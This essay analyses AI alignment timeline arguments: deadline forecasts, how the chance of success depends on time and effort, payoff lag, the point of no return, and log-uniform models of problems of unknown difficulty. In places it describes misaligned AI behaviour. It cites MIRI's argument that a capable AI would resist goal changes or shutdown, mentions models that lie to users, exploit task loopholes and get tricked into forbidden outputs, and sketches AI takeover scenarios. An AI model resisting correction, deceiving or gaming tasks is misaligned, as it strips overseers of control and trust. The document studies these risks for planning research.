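# Time-Remaining Arguments in AI Alignment: Deadlines, Chances of Success and the Choice of Research

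## What it means to say that time is running out

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many people who work on it believe they have limited time to solve it, because they expect AI systems before long that could do irreversible harm if they pursued the wrong things. They often conclude that researchers should favour work that gives results quickly, or that governments and companies should slow AI development down. Arguments of this kind, called time-remaining arguments, combine a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive with a view, usually unstated, of how the chance of solving alignment depends on the time available.

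*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a clear example. Interpretability is the attempt to understand the inner workings of an AI system, in this case well enough to find faults such as a tendency to deceive. Amodei would bet on its becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. But he also thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which may be before interpretability is ready. He therefore urges researchers to join the field and wants governments to restrict chip exports to China, since a lead of one or two years would let democracies slow down while interpretability catches up.

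Others put more weight on delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in all areas) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and proposes a worldwide halt that might last decades. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

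Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capable of irreversible harm may arrive within T years.
2. Developers must solve alignment before it arrives.
3. At the present rate they probably will not.
4. More time, or faster work, would raise the chance appreciably.
5. So fast work, or delay, should come first.

The T years are the window, and the date they end is the deadline. Forecasters disagree widely about that date, so a full treatment would give it a probability distribution, but a single number is enough to define the terms.

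### Why a late solution might be useless

The deadline is usually the arrival of transformative AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses the term for AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because it matters most for planning. People generally want their plans to produce results before it, and upheaval would probably disrupt plans that mature afterwards. Robert Wiblin, summarising a later interview with Ord, describes the same point as the deadline for alignment.

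MIRI's *The Problem* gives the strictest answer to why nobody could fix the problem afterwards. An AI that is good at long and difficult tasks must keep steering towards some outcome despite obstacles. Attempts to change its goal or shut it down are obstacles too, because either would stop it from bringing about that outcome. While the AI is weak, its developers can override it and try again. Once it is powerful enough to prevent this, a method for giving it the right goal comes too late, because nobody can apply it. MIRI concludes that developers will have to solve many of the problems on the first critical try.

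Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, disagrees. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve, finding and fixing mistakes with each new model. On this view, alignment is less like a problem with a fixed deadline. Experience so far fits Leike's account, but it comes from models that could not stop their developers from retraining them, and MIRI's argument concerns models that could. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026). If Irving is right, lessons from weaker models may not apply well to stronger ones.

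The argument still works with a softer deadline. Amodei says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that every advance improves the odds. On this view, "solved" means that the methods available when they are needed are good enough, and one can still ask how likely that is and how much an extra year would help.

A time-remaining argument also has to keep the same definition of alignment throughout. Haggstrom's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* takes alignment to include making AI systems put human well-being and a flourishing society first. That is more than making them do what developers and users intend, and a person could reasonably give the two goals quite different chances of success by the same date.

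### Height and slope

The success curve plots the probability that developers solve alignment by the deadline against the length of the window. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about the curve's height and slope, respectively, and neither implies the other. Premise 3, that alignment is not on track, means that the probability is low for the window we actually have. Premise 4, that more time would help, means that the probability rises appreciably as the window grows.

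Extra time can help less with a problem that looks more desperate, as two invented cases show. In the first, three extra years raise the chance of success from 20% to 21%. In the second, they raise it from 60% to 80%. The first looks more desperate because, without the extra years, failure is four times as likely as success. But each extra year adds an average of only a third of a percentage point in that case, compared with nearly seven points in the second, which is twenty times as much.

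The difference would change decisions. Suppose a three-year delay also lowered the chance of success by five percentage points in some other way, perhaps by making a war more likely. The delay would then lower the overall chance from 20% to 16% on the stubborn problem but raise it from 60% to 75% on the yielding one.

Being far from safe does not mean that a little more time would make us much safer. The two claims are easy to confuse because a low chance of success leaves a lot of room for improvement, but that room only limits how much extra time could add. At a 99% chance of success, extra time can add at most one percentage point. At 20%, it could in principle add eighty points, but it might add almost nothing within any delay that governments would agree to.

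Few papers give separate figures for the risk if superintelligence arrived now and for how much each extra year would reduce it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is an exception. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if superintelligence had arrived at the time of writing, and estimates that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. The constant rate is a guess about how several trends combine. Progress slows as researchers use up the easy discoveries, but it speeds up as more researchers join the field and as the techniques they study come to resemble those of the first superintelligence. The paper calls its figures very uncertain, and they rest on judgement rather than measurement. Still, because they are separate, a reader can accept one and dispute the other.

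More often, writers don't state how much extra time would reduce the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary on the AI 2040 scenario, holds that the longer people delay AI to work on alignment, the further the risk from AI falls, while other dangers grow, but it doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall. Scher and colleagues support their claim that developers are not on track by pointing to current models. Users can still trick these models into producing forbidden outputs, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. That is decent evidence about the chance of success on the current course, but it gives almost no indication of how much safer another five years would make us.

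How steep the curve has to be also depends on what the author wants. Scher and colleagues would hold back superintelligence for as long as alignment takes, so their proposal can work even if the curve stays flat for years, provided it rises eventually. Amodei's buffer of one or two years requires the curve to rise steeply almost at once. As some evidence for this, he notes that a year before he wrote, researchers could neither trace a model's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it, and by the time of writing they could do both. This is evidence of fast progress in interpretability, but how much we can infer from it about the chance of success depends on how far researchers still have to go. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and Anthropic had found only about 30 million in a medium-sized one.

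There is a similar gap in *How hard a problem is alignment*, which puts unusually explicit numbers on the argument. Its author's gut estimate is that alignment is about 10% done, or 20% excluding laborious detail work that AI might take over. The field has grown by roughly 20% a year. Five more years at that rate would bring total effort to about two and a half times today's, and alignment would be 25% or 50% done, depending on the starting estimate. If growth rose to 50% a year, total effort would reach about four times today's in those five years, and alignment would be 40% or 80% done. The essay therefore recommends at least doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

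These percentages are shares of a task, though, not probabilities. If the estimates were exact and success required the whole task, the field would miss a five-year deadline at either growth rate, and faster growth would not improve the chance of success. Faster growth has value because the estimates could easily be wrong, and the extra work might be enough. The essay also suggests that a half-finished or mostly finished solution might help persuade governments to pause. Both are sensible reasons to think the curve slopes upward, but neither follows from the percentages.

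### The value of time and the value of work

Premise 4 mentions more time and faster work in one breath. A little notation helps to separate them. Let P(T, E) be the probability that developers solve alignment by the deadline, given a window of T years and a total effort E over that window, measured in, say, researcher-years. The value of work is what one more unit of effort adds when the deadline stays where it is:

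P(T, E + 1) − P(T, E)

The value of time is what one more year adds. Researchers would not sit idle during that year, so it normally brings some extra effort with it. If e stands for that effort, the value of time is:

P(T + 1, E + e) − P(T, E)

Part of this gain, P(T, E + e) − P(T, E), comes from the extra labour, which a larger staff could have supplied within the original window. The remainder, P(T + 1, E + e) − P(T, E + e), can come only from the extra time. It will be large if the research consists of steps that must be done in sequence, or if it needs experiments on models that nobody has built yet. Hiring can substitute for delay when the remainder is small, but when it is large, a government that funds more research without moving the deadline gets only the smaller part of what a delay would give.

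The value of more work, like the value of more time, depends on how much it raises the chance of success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes the related point that someone who is unsure how tractable a problem is should judge the value of working on it by the average of their estimates. Evidence that alignment is hard affects that average but does not determine it.

A shorter window can therefore lower the chance of success while raising the value of each unit of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ten-year window gives a 70% chance of success and another hundred researcher-years would add one percentage point. A five-year window might give only a 40% chance, but the same hundred researcher-years might add two points because they would be a larger share of the total work. A researcher who learned that the deadline had moved closer would then have reason to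 be more pessimistic and also to think their own work more important.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note whose authors describe it as rough, suggests that a short window makes effort more valuable for some people and less valuable for others, depending on whether their effort can take effect in time. The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It judges that the risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower in the later worlds, but finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once should concentrate on 2027, because they could reduce the risk by more there. For funders it leans towards 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully when there is little time to start projects and train people to run them.

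### Payoff lag

A project's payoff lag is the time between starting it and its first effect on the chance of success. Testing a current model has a short payoff lag, because a developer that finds a flaw can act on it before releasing its next model. Amodei describes a practice exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

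Founding a research field takes far longer. Ord lists it, along with building an organisation and writing a book, among the activities that can bring large benefits but only after a number of years. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact. Interpretability research has also taken years, by Amodei's account. The early work, from 2014 to 2020, dealt with models that recognise images. Work on the foundations for language models followed in 2021, and then progress stalled for a period because each neuron seemed to mix many unrelated concepts. Only recently had Anthropic begun to use the methods to diagnose faults. So some of the teams in that quick exercise were using tools that had taken about a decade to develop.

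A project whose lag is longer than the window adds nothing to P(T, E), however good it is. This is the main reason for preferring quick projects when the deadline looks close. But "fast work" can mean either putting more effort into research each year or choosing research with a short payoff lag. Amodei recommends the former. He urges people to join a field that he expected to need five to ten years on its existing course, even though the window is perhaps two years. Anthropic also set itself the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Amodei wants to speed up a slow programme, while someone else with the same forecast might drop it for quicker projects. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing how likely the window is to outlast each project's lag, and how much each project would add if it did.

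## When the deadline falls, and what it is a deadline for

The survival function gives the chance that the window will outlast a project's payoff lag. If D is the date of the deadline, then

S(t) = P(D > t)

is the probability that the deadline has not arrived by time t. It starts at 1, provided the deadline has not already passed, and can only fall. A forecaster's median date is the point at which S(t) reaches one half.

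### A distribution instead of a date

Public discussion usually replaces this curve with a single year. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argues that nearly everyone should instead hold a broad distribution. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that any of those who disagree with them see the matter more clearly. Forecasters are also much less certain than their headline years suggest.

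His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. So his S(t) is roughly 90% in 2029, 80% in 2031, 50% in 2038 and 10% a century from now. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord kept the same median in July, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

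Ord's best example of hidden uncertainty is Daniel Kokotajlo, usually seen as a leading believer in short timelines. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. S(t) is therefore 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037.

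A single year can't summarize a forecast this wide. Most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the first year alone and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. Ord suspects that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. On his own distribution, someone who warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and someone who replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely are both right.

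Treating the deadline as a single date also leads to bad plans. Someone with Ord's forecast who plans for 2038 will count a project that matures in 2037 at full value and one that matures in 2039 as worthless, although each has about an even chance of being in time.

The same mistake distorts estimates of the chance of solving alignment, which should be an average over the possible deadlines. Take Kokotajlo's four periods and suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of success is 10% if the deadline falls in the current term, 30% in the next, 50% in the one after and 70% later. The overall chance is

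0.28 × 10% + 0.35 × 30% + 0.13 × 50% + 0.24 × 70% ≈ 37%

Someone who planned only for the most likely term would put it at 30% and would overlook that nearly half of the total comes from deadlines after January 2037.

Ord warns policymakers against misusing the uncertainty in two ways. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until the events arrive.

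### How the forecasts have moved

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected faster progress than Ord did. In March 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it would do so within five. Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, converts these into September 2028 and March 2031. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from about 15%. He raised it mainly because AI systems had begun to complete software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. He added that his numbers were not very stable, and that he had moved back towards later dates in the week before publication just by thinking about it more.

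The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, has revised its forecasts several times this year. It tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. They felt somewhat more confident in them because three different extrapolation methods gave similar dates.

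Then, in November, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been under 4%.

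All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its fuller model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. The forecasters' individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Even the lowest is above the 27% that Kokotajlo had given for much the same milestone by 2028 in the forecast Ord used.

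Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but moved less far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

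The case for later dates depends on factors that nobody has measured well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin said in July that fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but also saw a very real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills an AI needs to run AI research alone, or whether current training methods can produce all of them. Training on tasks with checkable answers may do little for messier work, such as managing a business. Even fully automated research might not go much faster if its experiments have to wait for computing power.

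The November evidence mainly concerns the last of these doubts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it comes from one company at a stage when people still do part of the research.

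Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This somewhat weakens Ord's argument from disagreement, because averaging the forecasts of informed people works well when their errors point in different directions. If most of them have underestimated progress, the average forecast will be too late.

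The evidence since March seems to us to justify shifting the whole distribution earlier, but not narrowing it. The biggest input is an estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The team's model also gave less than a 4% chance to something that happened within three months, so the team has good reason to expect more surprises, some of which could lengthen its timelines again.

### Forecasts of different events

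These forecasts imply the values of S(t) below. In one, Brendan Halstead, at the AI Futures Project, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, having lowered the model's figures because they seemed too confident. In another, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI that can train a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

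| Forecast | Event | Chance that it has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 90% in 2029; 80% in 2031; 50% in 2038 |
| Kokotajlo, as read by Ord, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 72% in January 2029; 37% in January 2033; 24% in January 2037 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 75% in September 2028; 50% in March 2031 |
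| Clark, 2026 | AI trains its successor without people | 70% in 2027; 40% at the end of 2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 40% in January 2030; 20% in January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% at the start of 2028 |

These rows give dates for different events, so they don't belong on one curve. An AI that writes all of a company's code may be unable to run its research, and an AI that runs the research may be unable to take over the world. Anyone who quotes Halstead's date as the deadline for alignment assumes that the remaining steps take almost no time.

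Subtracting one median from another doesn't give the length of those steps either. Greenblatt's median date for AI systems contributing more to AI research than people do was about three and a half years before his median date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Yet he expected the gap between the two milestones to be only about 1.75 years if the first arrived before 2035.

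Part of the reason is that delays have long tails. Suppose a first milestone will take 1, 2 or 10 years, each equally likely, and the second will then take another 1, 2 or 10. The median wait for each step is 2 years, but the median wait for both is 11, because in most cases at least one step takes 10. Subtracting the median wait for the first milestone from the median wait for both would suggest a gap of 9 years, when the median gap is 2. Someone planning to solve alignment after AI has automated research but before it becomes dangerous could easily make this mistake, and would then count on far more time than they are likely to have. Greenblatt also thinks that when the first milestone arrives early, progress afterwards tends to be fast, which shortens the gap further in the cases where time is scarcest.

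The forecasts also differ in what they assume about policy. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's figures mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down. A forecast that leaves out slowdowns is the right baseline for judging a proposed delay. But a researcher deciding whether to start a six-year project needs the probability that the deadline is more than six years away, including the possibility that governments or companies slow AI down. For that purpose, S(t) should be somewhat higher than these forecasts imply.

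A more basic objection to dating the deadline by a capability is that nobody can say exactly when AI has acquired that capability. One critic told Ord that his examples of transformative AI are vague and differ considerably. People might disagree for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. They may also have no clear way to tell who is permanently unemployable and who is only unemployed.

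Ord accepted that his examples are vague and might not coincide, but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wanted to know the date by which people must have solved alignment or paused AI development. A forecaster who predicts a verifiable milestone instead, such as AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, must still work out how its date relates to that deadline. The milestone's date also depends on the last few jobs to be replaced. If the law or personal relationships reserved 1% of the jobs for humans, that could delay the milestone indefinitely without making AI any less dangerous.

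We find this a good reply for a forecast with a median of 2038, where a year or two of vagueness hardly matters, but a weaker one for the November forecasts, where a year or two is most of the window. Ord concedes something similar when he compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can usefully plan for the cloud from below, but once they reach it they may disagree about whether they are in it.

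### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo proposed a different deadline for people trying to reduce the risk from AI, which is the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He called this the point of no return. It might come years before AI controls the world, or before the usual milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI.

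He gave three examples. In one, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it confined, but nobody can align it, and rivals are about to build and release their own and can't be persuaded of the danger in time. In another, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing them down is politically impossible. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has left public debate so polarised that governments and AI projects will never take the risk seriously.

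If the point of no return comes g years before a capability, the chance that it is not yet too late at time t is the capability's S(t + g), which is lower than its S(t). On Kokotajlo's figures from March, if g is four years, the chance that people can still change course in January 2029 is 37% rather than the 72% given by S(t).

The size and sign of g depend on the capability. Mowshowitz thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at not far below 50%. So he appears to expect people to keep some control for a while after AI can do AI research. That is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that people may lose control long before AI visibly rules the world.

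The point of no return also depends on what a person or institution could still do, so it is not the same for everyone. In the confined-AI example, it is already too late for a campaign to persuade the rivals, but a cheap and reliable alignment method might still help if they were willing to use it. In the example of the weaker systems, a slowdown is no longer politically possible, but technical work could continue. A government able to shut down data centres would have more time than a campaigner without money or allies.

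Kokotajlo allowed that influence might gradually disappear over several years, and that this might already have begun. If so, S(t) is a simplification, because it treats work as fully useful until a certain day and useless afterwards. In a gradual loss of control, the same work would become slightly less useful each year.

### When the important decisions get made

Levin would drop the idea of a deadline. He thinks the default answer to "timelines to what?" should be the time when the most important decisions get made, and he thinks these decisions are spread over many years. Some have probably been made already, and others will come shortly before or after the arrival of AI that could wipe out humanity. If humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and secure their civilisation, and those decisions may be among the most important they ever make.

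Greenblatt told him in conversation that roughly 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. So 85% of it remains at the start of 2029 and 60% at the start of 2033. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point falls at about the end of 2034. That is nearly four years after Greenblatt's median for the full automation of AI research, so on these numbers a plan that stops at automation leaves out more than half of the decision importance.

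The change is large enough to affect choices. Levin gives the example of a person considering a two-year master's degree. The degree looks better when Levin weights the years by decision importance than when he uses capability dates alone. He then adjusts for how much one person's work can achieve in each period, which makes the degree look less attractive.

These percentages combine a forecast of when decisions will arise with a judgement of how much each one matters. They are not probabilities of an event, so it is harder to say what would show them to be wrong. Greenblatt has endorsed them only as "something like" his view. Levin was probably writing soon after the March figures he cites, in which case the percentages predate the November forecasts.

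They are also too broad to serve as a deadline for alignment. In worlds where misaligned AI takes over in 2029, people have no important decisions left to make in 2037. The 40% after 2036 must come from worlds where people are still in charge, and in many of those they will presumably have already solved alignment or found some other way to keep AI under control. An adviser on how society should use advanced AI could use Greenblatt's figures roughly as they are, but an alignment researcher should count only the decisions that a better alignment method could still affect, and a larger share of those probably come early.

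## Chances of finishing a problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, even to within a factor of ten. The same is true of economical fusion power, and it was true of most famous mathematical problems before they were solved. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014, proposes a way to estimate the chance of solving such problems. His model converts a range of guesses about the total effort needed into a curve showing how the chance of success rises with effort. A year later, he used it to compare preparing for early AI with preparing for late AI.

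### From ignorance to a curve

Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in researcher-years. Researchers solve it completely once their total effort reaches D, and until then they have achieved nothing. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the probability that D is at most z.

Cotton-Barratt intends this for one-off problems, such as answering a research question for the first time, where past tasks give little guidance. His rough test of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30% of the probability. Someone that unsure has to spread their probability over several orders of magnitude. The distribution is then a wide, smooth hump when plotted against the logarithm of D, and it is nearly flat over any short stretch.

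He therefore replaces the hump with a box. Let x be the least effort that might plausibly be enough and y the most. The model treats ln D as equally likely to fall anywhere between ln x and ln y, which makes the distribution of D log-uniform. The box is ln(y/x) wide, and effort up to z covers ln(z/x) of that width, so

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the numerator wherever z started, so every doubling of total effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. This pattern is known as logarithmic returns. Differentiating gives the chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem:

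1 / (z ln(y/x))

This falls as 1/z, so a researcher-year adds half as much once total effort has doubled.

Researchers who have already spent z₀ without success have learned that D is greater than z₀, provided they would have recognised a solution. Cutting off the part of the box below z₀ and rescaling the rest gives

P(D ≤ z | D > z₀) = ln(z/z₀) / ln(y/z₀)

The chance of success in the next researcher-year is now 1/(z₀ ln(y/z₀)), which no longer depends on the lower bound x. This is higher than the estimate for the same researcher-year before work began, because the remaining probability covers a narrower range. Once z₀ passes about 37% of y, the formula gives the absurd result that each further failure raises the chance of success in the next researcher-year, because the box guarantees success by y. People who had got that far without success would do better to doubt their upper bound.

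A Pareto distribution avoids the problem by having no upper bound. It follows from assuming no typical scale of difficulty at all and then updating on the failure so far:

P(D ≤ z | D > z₀) = 1 − (z₀/z)^α

Here the next researcher-year succeeds with probability α/z₀, which is again inversely proportional to the work done. The drawback is that few people have any intuition about α, whereas most can at least argue about an upper bound.

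Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had earlier proposed a Pareto distribution for progress towards artificial general intelligence. As MIRI's *New Paper* describes it, they were estimating how long it would take people to get a clear idea of how much progress was still needed. They concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a normal distribution with the same median. A Pareto distribution is always densest at the present moment, so it puts more of its probability into the next few years.

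### A worked example

Suppose alignment researchers have spent 10,000 researcher-years without solving the problem, and that its difficulty is log-uniform up to 10 million researcher-years. The upper bound is 1,000 times the effort so far, and ln 1,000 is about 6.91. Each doubling of total effort therefore adds 0.693/6.91, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of having solved the problem. The table compares a field that does 2,000 researcher-years of work a year with one whose total effort grows by 25% a year.

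| Window | Total effort at 2,000 a year | Chance of success | Total effort growing 25% a year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12,000 | 2.6% | 12,500 | 3.2% |
| 5 years | 20,000 | 10% | 30,500 | 16% |
| 10 years | 30,000 | 16% | 93,100 | 32% |
| 20 years | 50,000 | 23% | 867,000 | 65% |

In the steady field, the first year adds 2.6 points and the tenth adds only 1.0. In the growing field, every year adds about 3.2 points, but sustaining that takes far more people. The growing field does 2,500 researcher-years of work in its first year and about 18,600 in its tenth.

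Time matters in this model only because it allows more work to be done. If a steady field doubled its staff, it would reach a 16% chance of success in five years instead of ten. If part of the research takes time that hiring cannot shorten, delay is worth more than these figures imply.

The example also supports the earlier point that a shorter window can lower the chance of success while making work more valuable. In the steady field, a hundred extra researcher-years add about 0.07 points to the chance of success if the window is five years and 0.05 if it is ten.

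The results are not very sensitive to the upper bound. Each doubling adds 15 percentage points with a bound of 1 million researcher-years and 6 with a bound of 1 billion, so a thousandfold disagreement about the worst case changes the value of a doubling by a factor of only 2.5. Replacing the box with a Pareto distribution makes even less difference over ten years. If α is 0.145, which gives the next researcher-year the same chance of success as before, the steady field has a 9.5% chance of finishing within five years and 15% within ten. The two models differ substantially only at enormous levels of effort. At 10 million researcher-years, the chance of success is 100% under the box and 63% under the Pareto distribution.

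*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* also uses a baseline of a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources for the same 10% chance, and one ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved with a single doubling. The essay argues that both are rare among problems people seriously consider, excluding those, like teleportation, that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to approach. One commenter thought this too generous, because a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and has run out of things to learn may have less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100.

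In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt called logarithmic returns essentially an ignorance prior, meaning a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. Alignment researchers know something about theirs. For example, they can be fairly confident that nobody will finish it next month. Because the model allows some chance of success at every moment, it probably exaggerates how much the first year or two can add to the total chance. This error is minor over a 20-year window but serious for anyone who expects the deadline in 2027.

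### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematical conjectures offer a rough check, because people record when they are posed and when they are proved or refuted. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the share still open falls roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. A conjecture open for two centuries thus seems about as likely to be resolved next year as one open for ten years.

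The Pareto model predicts a constant yearly chance when effort grows exponentially. If mathematical effort doubles every 20 years, each doubling settles about 11% of the conjectures still open. This is close to 10% partly by luck, since a doubling time of 40 years would give 21%. Bergal also warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember. Old ones may be more memorable if someone solved them, and unusually hard ones may be more famous.

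The data end in 2020, and the pattern has since broken. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859. At the old rate, mathematicians would solve only about three problems a year from a list of 500. Their failures on the Riemann hypothesis showed how hard it was for people using the methods they had, but were a poor guide to how hard it was with AI. An estimate of alignment's difficulty in human researcher-years could mislead in the same way if AI systems come to do most of the research. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

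The AI results also show how widely difficulty can vary among problems that all look hard. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of those fully and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took on average about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro model's computing. At that level of effort, more than 90% of the problems yielded nothing publishable, yet the successes included 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. These results are consistent with a wide spread of difficulty, but they give only one point on the curve of success against effort, so they can't show whether returns are logarithmic.

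### Why a best guess misleads

People who argue that time is running out often reason from a single estimate of how much work alignment will take. Suppose their best guess is 25,000 researcher-years, and they expect researchers to have done 20,000 by the deadline. The field then looks likely to fall a little short, and another 10,000 researcher-years seems likely to be enough to solve the problem.

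If the difficulty could instead be anything from 10,000 to 10 million, the same push raises the chance of success by ln(30,000/20,000)/6.91, or about 6 points, compared with 18 points for a range of 10,000 to 100,000. The push matters only if the true difficulty lies between 20,000 and 30,000, which is less likely when the range is wider. With the wide range, the field has a 10% chance of succeeding without the push and will probably fail even with it.

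A gain of six percentage points in the chance of success can still be worth an enormous effort if failure means human extinction. But the effort probably won't decide the outcome, and people who join it need a better reason than that the field is close to solving the problem.

### Where the model breaks down

The model gives the wrong shape if part of the work is predictable. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that combines a piece of unknown difficulty with a known amount of routine labour. He later pointed out that COVID-19 vaccines were like this. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

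Suppose that alignment needs 15,000 researcher-years of routine testing, none of it done yet, on top of the unknown research in the example. A field of constant size supplies 10,000 researcher-years in five years, so it can't succeed in that time. In ten years it supplies 20,000, which leaves 5,000 for research after the testing and gives about a 6% chance of success. The second five years now add more than the first, so the success curve starts flat and then bends upwards, as S-shaped curves do.

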